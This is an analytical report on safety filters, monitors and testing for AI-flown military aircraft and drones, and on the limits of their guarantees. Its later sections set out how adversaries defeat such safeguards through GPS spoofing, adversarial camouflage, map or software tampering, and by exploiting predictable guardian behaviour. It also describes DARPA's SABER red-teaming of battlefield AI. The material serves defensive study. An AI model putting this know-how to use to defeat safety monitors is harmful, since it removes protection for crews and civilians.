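An envelope protection monitor sets the selector switch. It tracks quantities such as g-force, airspeed and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), and gives the pilot control if any of them passes its limit or if the pilot asks for control. The selector also switches to the pilot if the filter sends an error signal.

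| Safeguard | What it checks | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Distance from the lead, position inside the geofence | Changes the network's command as little as possible |
| Envelope protection monitor | G-force, airspeed, angle of attack and similar limits | Disconnects the network and filter, and gives the pilot control |
| Safety pilot | Whatever the pilot can see, including risks that the filter ignores | Takes control |

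The monitor's limits are tighter than the aircraft's own, which leaves the pilot room to recover. The filter must work within the monitor's limits. If it turned too hard to avoid the lead aircraft, it would trip the monitor, and the pilot would have to finish the manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues leave open how much buffer the filter needs to make such trips rare.

These safeguards are not fully independent, because the network, filter and monitor all receive the same position reports. The monitor also doesn't check the distance to the lead, so if the lead's reported position is wrong, the last protection against a collision is a pilot looking out of the window. The test plan therefore restricts all flights to daylight and good weather. Within 500 feet, the wingman should also stay at or below the lead's altitude so that the safety pilot can see the lead.

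### Looking for unsafe control actions

This design is based on system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the Army aviation safety office also fits into the US safety standard. For Have Leash, the losses to avoid are death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and a failed mission.

Hobbs and colleagues then list six hazards that could lead to them: flying too close to another aircraft or the ground, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, manoeuvring too violently, losing the recorded data, and not carrying out the planned test. Losing data is a safety problem because the crew has to fly the test again and take the same risks twice.

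Next, the analysts draw a diagram of all the controllers and the signals between them. They call a signal an unsafe control action if its presence, absence or timing could lead to a hazard.

Consider the signal from the filter to the control selector. One unsafe control action is that the filter leaves the network's command unchanged when that command would take the wingman too close to the lead. The filter's software may have failed, reports of the lead's position may have stopped arriving, or the reports may be wrong. Each possible cause produces its own requirements:

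- If the filter fails to correct the command because of an error, it must tell the pilot and send an error signal, and the selector must give the pilot control automatically.
- If reports stop, the wingman must follow a contingency plan once it can no longer estimate the lead's position well enough.
- To catch wrong reports, both aircraft must check that each value is reasonable.

Wrong reports are the hardest to deal with, because the filter may not detect that anything is wrong. Suppose both aircraft are flying at 400 knots with the wingman 200 feet behind, and the lead's position arrives half a second late. The lead covers about 340 feet in that time, so unless the software corrects for the delay, the filter will place the lead 140 feet behind the wingman. It might then speed the wingman up to get away from that false position, straight towards the real lead. A position only half a second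 old would pass most checks. Hobbs and colleagues require the wingman to tolerate small delays, but designers still have to decide how long a delay counts as small.

Before anyone built the system, the analysis led to new signals in the design that let the crew adjust the filter, see the state of the network and selector, and record what the network and filter did. The analysis also showed that if the crew has to change the geofence in flight, as it may when conditions on the test range change, the new boundary could be too close for the wingman to turn away in time. The interface must therefore check the new boundary before the filter receives it, and the safety pilot should be flying when the boundary changes.

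Hobbs and colleagues also found that some rules don't suit a filter. For example, the wingman should approach the lead at less than 10 feet per second when it is 100 to 300 feet away, and should stay at least 50 feet from the path the lead has flown in the past minute, to avoid its jet wash. Crossing the jet wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it can cause a loss of control. They use such "soft" constraints to train the network and leave the safety pilot to judge violations in flight. They also require the pilot to know that the filter doesn't enforce these constraints.

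STPA gives no probabilities, so someone still has to decide how often the filter may miss a danger or correct a safe command. The method also can't show that the analysts have thought of everything. This analysis covers only two aircraft with no enemy.

The test plan reduces the risk further by changing one thing at a time. The lead aircraft can be simulated at first, so the wingman cannot collide with it. The team tests the filter with a scripted controller before using the network, because a script can be written to issue dangerous commands, which a well-trained network may rarely do. The team would then fly one network trained without the filter and another trained with it. The Guardrails flights of September 2024 ran similar filter tests on the X-62A, with a human pilot giving the dangerous commands.

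### AI dogfights in the X-62A

The X-62A had flown with AI at the controls by then. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's (DARPA) Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme began with AI agents in simulated F-16s, which won all five fights against human pilots. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), those agents had not yet been trained to follow safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the jet. Winning in that simulator was therefore poor evidence that an agent was fit to fly a real jet.

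The agents first flew the X-62A in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the jet spent two weeks fighting a crewed F-16. It flew defensively at first and moved to nose-to-nose attacks after the team had gained confidence. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across the 21 flights.

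The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That figure is probably their closing speed, in which case they would have covered the remaining distance in about 1.1 seconds. The agents had to obey combat training rules, but neither Kohler nor Defense News gives the minimum separation those rules required, so it's unclear how much margin was left.

Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI independently, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but automatic limits could also disconnect an agent, and neither account gives how often they did, if ever. The officials in charge declined to say how often the AI won. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely.

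The combat demonstrations continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*. In April, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told senators he would ride in the AI-flown jet with a pilot who would just watch, and he did so in May.

### Collaborative combat aircraft

The ACE officials expected their lessons to carry over to collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. The two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Neither has a cockpit, so neither can carry a safety pilot, the last safeguard on the X-62A.

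Each Collaborative Combat Aircraft runs two separate sets of software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the flight software, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying. The mission software, or "AI pilot", takes a basic direction from a person, works out the manoeuvres and commands the flight software. Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing mission software for the programme.

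The U.S. Air Force owns the standard for the mission software, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. Its *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) presents the standard as a way to avoid dependence on a single supplier. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* describes a test in which a person on the ground sent commands to Collins' software on a YFQ-42A, and the software carried them out for more than four hours.

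The split has much the same safety advantage as a separate filter, because engineers can retrain or replace the AI pilot without changing the software that keeps the aircraft in the air. The drawback is an extra connection, where messages can get lost or the two programs can interpret them differently.

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. The YFQ-44A followed at the end of October with an autonomous take-off and landing (Aeronautics Magazine, *Air Force achieves breakthrough in pilot-drone teaming with F-22 test*). The Air Force tested control of drones from fighters in stages. On October 21, 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an existing General Atomics drone (Defense One, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*, 2025). In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew beside the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A without controlling them.

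In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone for the first time. According to D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, the pilot gave high-level tactical directives, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The flight involved only one drone, so it provides little evidence of how well a pilot could supervise several.

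Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several aircraft in formation the following month and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range. These flights had the same collision hazard as Have Leash, but with no pilot on board to watch the other aircraft. If all the aircraft run the same software, they may also make the same mistake at the same time.

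The YFQ-44A was the first to fire a live missile, an AIM-120, in a test announced in July 2026. The target was digital, so no real aircraft was at risk. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* explains that the team first flew with inert missiles to check the handling, then tested the data link to the weapon in simulation. A human operator decides whether to release a weapon.

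The YFQ-44A carries its missiles externally and the YFQ-42A carries them in internal bays, so missile integration may be quite different for the two aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. In Defense News on December 1, 2026, Stassis reported the first shot from an internal bay, again using an AIM-120 against a digital target.

Progress has been rapid, but announcements of firsts rarely include the number of attempts, failures or human interventions, so nobody can work out a failure rate from them. The Air Force awarded the first production contracts in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). That was before the live missile shots, the formation flight and the F-22's control of a YFQ-44A, so any design fault those tests revealed could already affect aircraft on order.

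### The YFQ-42A crash

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the company's president, David Alexander, said the fault came from a new, high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype. General Atomics changed the software and announced on May 21 that flights had resumed after a joint review with the Air Force.

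The fault was in the flight software, below the AI pilot. A guardian between the AI pilot and the autopilot could probably have done very little, because it can change only the commands sent to the autopilot. If the guardian had cut a requested 10-degree climb to 5 degrees, the autopilot would still have calculated the control movements from the wrong weight and balance.

The guardian could even share the error. The speed at which a wing stalls rises with the square root of the aircraft's weight. If an aircraft weighs 20% more than its software has calculated, a predicted stall speed of 120 knots is really about 131. A filter that enforced a minimum of 125 knots would then let the aircraft stall. (This is only an illustration, since General Atomics doesn't say whether the calculated weight was too high or too low.)

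A safeguard alongside the autopilot would have had a better chance. The X-62A's monitor checks the aircraft's actual motion and shuts off the experimental controls when that motion exceeds a limit. An uncrewed jet could use a similar monitor with a simple second flight controller that tolerates a wide range of weights. But an aircraft needs height to recover, and it has very little just after takeoff.

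The best protection may therefore have been a check on the ground. Software could have compared the calculated weight and balance with the fuel on board and the load on each wheel, and blocked take-off if they disagreed. This would have worked only if the miscalculation was present before take-off, which is unclear from the published explanation.

Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme for the Air Force, says in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the response to the crash validates accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. It is better to find such a fault over an empty desert than during a mission. His argument is weaker for faults that appear only in conditions the tests leave out, because those remain operational risks. The December missile shot is mildly reassuring on this point, since releasing a missile changes an aircraft's weight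 and usually its balance, though it was a single shot.

### The Navy's drone boats

The US Navy had two accidents while testing drone boats in 2025, according to a Reuters investigation that August. In one, a support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water, and the captain was rescued. A few weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat ran into its side and jumped over its deck. BlackSea made one of these boats, and its rival Saronic made the other.

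An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The explanation of the YFQ-42A crash comes from the aircraft's maker. Both accounts are weaker evidence than a published independent investigation.

| Accident | Reported cause | Safeguard that might have helped |
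|---|---|---|
| YFQ-42A crash | Autopilot miscalculated weight and centre of gravity | Check before take-off, or an independent backup flight controller |
| Drone boat accelerated under tow | Software failure and human error, including poor communication between systems | A rule that cuts engine power while the boat is under tow |
| Drone boat hit a stalled one | The same mixture | A collision filter on the moving boat, with its own sensors |

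In each of these explanations, the fault was in the software that carries out commands or in the connections between systems, not in a learned controller's choice of manoeuvre. A safety analysis that concentrated on the neural network would have missed it. STPA is well suited to such faults because it examines every signal between components.

A collision filter should run on the boat itself, next to the engine and steering controls. If it is part of the outside autonomy software, a communication failure can disable it along with the controller it is meant to check. The towing rule would be simple to enforce, but someone would first have to recognize the need for it.

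### What a run of successes can establish

Tests are good at revealing common faults and bad at ruling out rare ones. Suppose each trial has the same chance p of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

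p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n. This approximation is slightly too high when n is small.

| Trials without a failure | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 21 | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

With no failures in 21 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13%. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials alone can't show that. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Engineers who fix a fault and restart the count from zero are assuming that the fix worked and caused no new faults.

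Applying the rule to all 21 of the X-62A's flights would overstate the evidence. Kohler's report that nobody used the safety switch covers only the dogfights, which were some of those flights. The software also changed by more than 100,000 lines between flights, so they were not repeated trials of one system. The lowest bound this record could support is therefore 13% per flight, and it would not apply to flights in cloud, at night or with a damaged sensor.

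A test in which nothing goes wrong also leaves the safeguards untested. If the safety pilots never took over in the dogfights, those flights can't show whether a pilot would take over in time when two jets are a second apart. For a filter, n should count the times it had to act. If it had to act on five of 21 flights and worked every time, its failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Scripted dangerous commands can give the filter many more chances to act than ordinary flying does.

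Hobbs and colleagues write that verifying an autonomous controller by traditional means may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. That figure is unreliable for aircraft because the study they cite is about self-driving cars and counts miles, not hours. Even so, showing that a jet crashes less than once in 100,000 flights would take about 300,000 flights without a crash, all with the same software.

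Layers of protection can avoid this problem. Suppose the network makes a dangerous request on one flight in 100, the filter misses one dangerous request in 100, and the safety pilot misses one in ten of those that get past the filter. If these failures are independent, the jet crashes once in 100,000 flights. Engineers could support the three figures separately, each at 95% confidence, with about 300, 300 and 30 trials.

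But the result depends heavily on the network, the filter and the pilot failing independently. Suppose that on one flight in 1,000 a false position causes the network and the filter to fail together. The pilot still misses one case in ten, which adds one crash per 10,000 flights and raises the total to about one in 9,000. Six hundred trials that test the network and the filter separately might never reveal this fault, because it appears only when both rely on the same bad data. Without a safety pilot, the aircraft would crash about ten times as often, unless a remote operator or a backup with its own sensors could catch the failures the pilot would have caught.

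## What happens to the guarantees when an enemy interferes?

A safety filter's guarantee depends on its model of the vehicle, its state estimate, the vehicle's control authority, the rules, and the filter's software. In testing, these mostly fail by accident, but an enemy can look for the weakest one and attack it at the worst moment.

### False and missing positions

Jamming drowns satellite signals in noise, so a receiver can't calculate its position. Spoofing sends stronger counterfeit signals that make the receiver report a wrong position. Spoofing is usually the greater danger to a filter because software can easily detect a missing position, but a false one may look normal.

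Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, describes large-scale spoofing in which Russian transmitters in Kaliningrad feed Ukrainian long-range drones false coordinates, and some stray into NATO airspace. Lithuania counted 36 such transmitters in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025. They have a reach of up to 450 km. One stray drone exploded at a Latvian oil depot. A geofence that relied on the same false position would not have stopped it. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reports that interference along NATO's borders was still affecting the drones' routes in November.

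Losing a GPS position can be dangerous too. On May 14, 2026, an air ambulance hit a 9,950-foot ridge in New Mexico shortly after midnight, killing all four people on board. According to *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians* (Vincent, 2026), the US military was jamming GPS at a nearby test range, and the pilot had reported the interference. Investigators have not yet determined the cause, so jamming is only a plausible explanation.

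### A 50-metre error and the cost of allowing for it

Suppose the vehicle in the wall example is travelling at 60 m/s and is really 350 m from the wall. It needs 360 m to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable. But a spoofer has shifted its reported position back by 50 m. The filter's designers allowed for errors of up to 20 m, so the filter calculates

h = 400 − 360 − 20 = 20 m

and classifies the state as safe. If the primary controller requests constant speed, a Simplex filter allows it for another third of a second, then brakes fully. The vehicle hits the wall at about 17 m/s. The proof behind the filter is still correct, but it covers only errors of up to 20 m.

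An allowance of 50 m would have prevented this crash, because the filter would have started braking when the true distance was 360 m. The table shows the drawbacks of wider allowances for this vehicle and for a jet that must stay clear of both sides of a valley 600 m wide.

| Allowed position error | Highest speed at a reported 400 m from the wall | Usable width of the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 63 m/s | 600 m |
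| 20 m | 62 m/s | 560 m |
| 50 m | 59 m/s | 500 m |
| 100 m | 55 m/s | 400 m |
| 200 m | 45 m/s | 200 m |
| 300 m | 32 m/s | None |

Small margins have little downside, but a 300 m margin forces the jet to climb out of the valley and into view of the enemy's radar. Spoofing that sends a drone into the wrong country involves errors of many kilometres, which no practical margin covers. A margin can absorb ordinary sensor error and small shifts, but the vehicle needs another way to detect large shifts.

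Within their limits, filters with an error allowance work well. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), a simulation study, all 720 runs without a safety filter ended in collisions, and none did with it. Across a larger set of 21,088 runs, drones overlapped slightly in five. Four of those were traffic jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones, and the fifth had four times the usual position noise. In all five, the filter repeatedly found no safe move and had to choose the least bad one. This failure rate is very low, but an enemy would try to create the crowding and noise that caused the failures.

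### Cross-checking sensors

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, built a filter that does not rely on any single sensor. Their drone has eight readings, with two for position and two for velocity along each of two axes. The software leaves out one reading at a time and checks whether the other seven are consistent, given the drone's recent commands. Each consistent set gives a plausible state, and the filter chooses the command closest to the requested one that is safe for all of these states. If the wall vehicle had readings of 400 m and 350 m and could not rule out either, such a filter would brake as if the wall were 350 m away.

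In simulation, an ordinary filter worked despite a 0.5 m shift in one position reading because its buffer absorbed the error. On a real drone confined to a 6 m square, a 1.5 m shift took the drone out of bounds. The new filter kept the drone inside, but the drone flew more cautiously on one side. This is probably because a constant shift doesn't affect velocity, so the true and shifted positions both remained plausible and the drone had to stay in bounds for both. That would leave it about 4.5 m of the 6 m width.

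The proof assumes that at most one reading is false and that a safe command always exists. If there is no safe command, the drone stops in mid-air, which a jet can't do. The hardware trial was also easier than a real attack. Tan and colleagues duplicated one set of readings and altered the copy in software. Real spoofing would probably fool two satellite receivers in the same way, and the check would then accept the false position they agreed on.

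Useful cross-checks therefore need sensors that work on different principles. Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, but its error grows over time. If the error grew by 30 m a minute, it would use up a 40 m margin in 80 seconds, which is long enough to cover a short gap in GPS. A longer gap requires position fixes from another source. The AI Accelerator's flight demonstration of navigation by the Earth's magnetic field is promising, although a filter would also need a firm limit on the error of each fix.

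Better antennas can keep satellite navigation working for longer. Russia has fitted larger ones to its Shahed attack drones, and Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded drone, according to officials and experts cited in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026). This evidence comes from an actual war, but it shows only that the antennas made the drones harder to jam.

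### Misleading images

A camera doesn't depend on radio signals, but an enemy can change what it sees. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a self-driving system that misjudged another car's position because of camouflage on it. The error grew from 0.42 m to 1.16 m over three frames, so the other car seemed to be drifting into the system's path, and the system abandoned an overtaking manoeuvre. Errors can also make a system underestimate a danger. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) includes research in which a vehicle failed to detect the car ahead or judged it to be farther away than it was.

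A safety filter can't correct either mistake if it takes the other car's position from the same network. But fooling a network doesn't always change what the vehicle does. The taxonomy also covers work that found existing attempts to hide objects from detection failed to affect the driving system as a whole.

Nobody knows how well such attacks would work in combat. DARPA's *SABER* programme page (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) calls the operational security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown" because researchers have mostly tested attacks under controlled conditions. The programme is building a red team to find weaknesses in its own side's autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft by attacking them. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) sets out a 24-month plan with repeated exercises in battlefield settings.

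*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (SAM Daily, 2026) dates the contract to February 1, 2026. If the work takes the full 24 months, it will end in early 2028, well after the first production contracts for collaborative combat aircraft.

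### Damage and tampering

Damage can make the filter's model wrong and reduce its control authority at once. Suppose a hit halves the wall vehicle's braking to 2.5 m/s². At 60 m/s it now needs 720 m to stop. If it was 400 m from the wall, its margin falls from 40 m to −320 m before the filter can react. To guard against such a hit, the vehicle would have to slow to about 45 m/s by that point on every trip. No filter can restore lost braking, although the adaptive filter of Daş and colleagues can allow for controls of unknown strength.

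An altered map breaks the guarantee differently, because the filter still works correctly but enforces the wrong rule. If someone lowered a ridge by 100 m in a terrain map like the one Auto GCAS uses, a jet flying 60 m above the mapped ground would hit the real ridge 40 m below its top. A digital signature can show that a map hasn't been changed since it was approved, but not that it was accurate when approved. A radar altimeter provides an independent check, but it measures the height directly below the aircraft, so it may give very little warning of a steep ridge ahead.

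Tampered software is worse, because the proof applies only to the code that engineers analysed. Running the filter on a separate computer from the AI pilot makes it harder to compromise both at once. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that the programme's attacks may include tampering with the environment in which a model runs. The programme excludes large language models.

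### Lost links

Uncrewed vehicles often depend on a remote operator as the last safeguard, and jamming can cut the link to that operator. Defence Innovation Network's *Self-Governance in Trusted Autonomous Systems* describes an Australian university project with BAE Systems and argues that a vehicle must make up for a lost link by governing itself more. The vehicle's designers have to decide beforehand what it will do when the link is lost.

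| Behaviour | When it may be the safest choice | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The vehicle knows its position and has a clear route home | Spoofing sends it to the wrong place, or an enemy waits on a predictable route |
| Loiter | The interruption is likely to be short and the area is quiet | It runs out of fuel or becomes an easy target |
| Continue | The mission is urgent and conditions are unlikely to change | Nobody can call it off |
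| Self-destruct | Capture would be worse than loss, and nobody is below | Debris hurts people, or an enemy destroys vehicles merely by jamming them |

None of these is always safest, as the jet in the valley shows. Whether it should turn back or carry on depends on whether the launcher has moved next to the block of flats, and the jet would have received that news over the link it has lost.

Stopping has its own risks at sea. China's navy seized an uncrewed American surveillance vessel in December 2016, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Chinese Defence Ministry defended the seizure as a duty. A drone boat that stops when it loses contact would be easier to seize.

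A commander can set a different behaviour for each stage of the mission, such as returning before the valley and continuing once inside it. This should work better than one fixed rule, but it still depends on the commander's guesses before take-off.

### Treating the enemy as an opponent in a game

An enemy can also defeat a filter by manoeuvring, without touching its sensors. Suppose a hostile vehicle that can approach at up to 10 m/s replaces the wall. The closing speed is then 70 m/s, and the friendly vehicle has to brake and then reverse at 10 m/s to get away. That takes 70²/(2×5) = 490 m of separation, compared with 360 m for the fixed wall. A vehicle with a 40 m margin against the wall would therefore be 90 m too close to this opponent.

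Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis solves such games in general. It calculates a value V for every state, which is the closest the vehicle will come to failure if it does its best to stay safe and the opponent does its best to prevent that. V satisfies

∂V/∂t + max_u min_d (∇V · f(x, u, d)) = 0

where u is the vehicle's command, d is the opponent's action and f gives the resulting rate of change of the state x. The computer starts from the failure states and works backwards in small steps, never letting V rise, so that a failure at any time counts. Where V is zero or less, the opponent can force a failure within the chosen time. Everywhere else, the vehicle has a response that keeps it safe for that long, whatever the opponent does.

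This is a much stronger result than a test against a few enemy tactics. But the computer has to store V on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. With 31 points for each quantity, the numbers are as follows.

| Quantities in the state | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 961 |
| 3 | 29,791 |
| 4 | 923,521 |
| 6 | About 890 million |
| 24 | About 6 × 10³⁵ |

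In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved small games fast enough to use the results while a robot moves. On a workstation graphics card, their program solves a standard three-quantity pursuit game 112 times a second and a coarse four-quantity game 61 times a second. A computer small enough for a robot solved the four-quantity game 19 times a second. A vehicle could therefore update its safe set when the wind changes or it detects damage. A finer four-quantity grid took 0.22 seconds even on the workstation, and Weekly and Bayen say that computation still grows exponentially with the number of quantities. They have not yet compared a continually updated safety filter with a precomputed one on the same robot.

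*Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* (Bui, Monckton and Chen, 2025) studies a game in which one drone defends an area and another tries to reach it. Fully describing the state of the two drones takes 24 quantities, 12 for each. The paper reduces these to nine by using simpler models of motion, then splits the game into a horizontal game with six quantities and a vertical game with three. The defender is certain to win if it can win both smaller games and can match the attacker's height before the attacker could reach the area. Computing the horizontal game took three hours for 22 seconds of play.

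The simplified attacker can change speed instantly, which is a cautious assumption. However, the defender is twice as fast as the attacker. In one test with added obstacles, Bui and colleagues could obtain a guarantee only after slowing the attacker further and making the defender more responsive. They tested the method only in simulation and assumed that the defender knows the attacker's position and speed perfectly, though a real attacker would try to hide both.

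Neural networks can approximate larger games. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) applies one to a game with two pursuers and one evader, described by ten quantities. As Weekly and Bayen point out, such approximations are quick to use but harder to certify, so a designer gets a more realistic game but loses some of the guarantee.

### Predictable caution

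A vehicle that always avoids danger gives other people a way to control it. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, explain that if self-driving cars always yield, pedestrians learn to walk out every time and the cars make no progress. They tested a model in which the car sometimes holds its course, so that pedestrians face a very small risk of collision or a larger risk of an uncomfortably close pass. The model fitted people's behaviour well in an experiment with a real vehicle, conducted under safety restrictions.

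Suppose an opponent gains G when the vehicle gives way and loses C in a collision. If the vehicle holds its course with probability q, the opponent expects

(1 − q)G − qC

which is negative when q is more than G/(G + C). For a pedestrian who values avoiding a collision at 100 times the time saved, a 1% chance is enough. If the opponent is a cheap drone whose loss costs only twice what it gains, q has to exceed 33%. An opponent who wants to ram the vehicle can't be deterred at all. The approach that may work on pedestrians is therefore much less useful in war.

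In *Dual-Stage Safe Herding Framework for Adversarial Attacker in Dynamic Environment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated defending robots that drive hostile vehicles away from protected areas and into chosen regions. An enemy might well steer a friendly vehicle in the same way if its guardian always turns away.

A guardian that acts only at the last moment, as Auto GCAS does, is harder to exploit because the opponent has to come very close. Choosing at random between equally safe escapes would also help, but it could reduce trust, since F-16 test pilots trusted Auto GCAS partly because its recovery was familiar. The crew or commander could also be allowed to switch the guardian off, which would stop the enemy from using it for control but would also remove its protection.

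Spoofing already pushes airline crews towards that choice. A workgroup report presented at ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, calls the number of false ground-proximity alerts "astounding" and warns that the warning system doesn't work correctly after spoofing, even once GPS returns. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, notes that crews can't mute the spoken warnings and must either ignore them or fly the required evasive manoeuvre. Its interference guide, updated in 2026, lists false terrain warnings as a sign of spoofing, according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*. The guide also says pilots may come to mistrust cockpit systems and respond late to alerts, as RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* reports.

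Garmin's *Suspected Spoofing* (2026), part of a cockpit manual, allows pilots to inhibit nuisance terrain alerts. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) suggests inhibiting only the look-ahead function, and only at cruise altitude where the operator has approved the procedure. This is a sensible compromise for an airliner, which is well above the terrain at cruise. A jet at 200 feet has no such margin, so it needs a second source of terrain information before its crew or software can safely ignore the first.

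## What keeps decisions to use force within bounds?

Auto GCAS can compare a flight path with a map because a ridge's location doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But whether a jet may fire at a building depends on who is using the building, who else is inside and what the attack would achieve. An enemy has reasons to hide this information, and the law of war requires people to weigh some of these factors against each other but gives no scale for doing so.

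### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out three duties. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts much of it as customary law.

Distinction means attacking only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse that is a lawful target in March may therefore no longer be one in April. If attackers doubt whether a house or school is in military use, Additional Protocol I requires them to presume that it isn't.

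Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

In the valley example, the jet's target has moved next to a block of flats. If 40 people are at home and the blast would kill each of them with a probability of 25%, the expected civilian death toll is ten. The launcher has a 50% chance of shooting down a helicopter with 20 soldiers aboard, so the expected death toll among the soldiers is also ten. A computer can calculate both figures, but the fact that they are equal has no legal meaning. The Protocol sets no ratio for weighing civilians against soldiers, and military advantage isn't simply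 the number of soldiers saved. A safety filter needs a function h that reaches zero at the edge of the safe set, and there is no agreed function for when civilian harm becomes "excessive".

Other parts of the law are easier to turn into tests.

| Check | What a computer needs | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | Position and a boundary | Where to draw the boundary |
| Time | A clock and a deadline | How long the information about the target stays good |
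| Target class | A sensor and a classifier | Whether this particular target is lawful now |
| Protected-site list | Coordinates and the weapon's blast radius | Which sites are missing, and whether one has lost its protection |
| Expected civilian harm | Data on people, buildings and weapon effects | Whether the harm is excessive |

The zone, time and site checks can be as strict as a geofence. For example, if the blast reaches 150 m and the position error is at most 20 m, the jet must aim at a point at least 170 m from every listed hospital.

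The check on target class is much weaker. Suppose the valley contains 1,000 vehicles, ten of them launchers. A classifier that recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers will flag about 9.5 launchers and 9.9 other vehicles, so just over half its alerts will be wrong. Even a correct alert doesn't show whether the crew is trying to surrender.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

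The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

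Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander might satisfy it by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, then releasing a weapon to find targets itself. One argument for this flexibility is that a gun defending a ship against a salvo of missiles needs different supervision from a drone searching a town. The drawback is that outsiders can rarely tell when a weapon fails to meet the requirement.

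Another requirement, closer to a guardian, is that the weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator.

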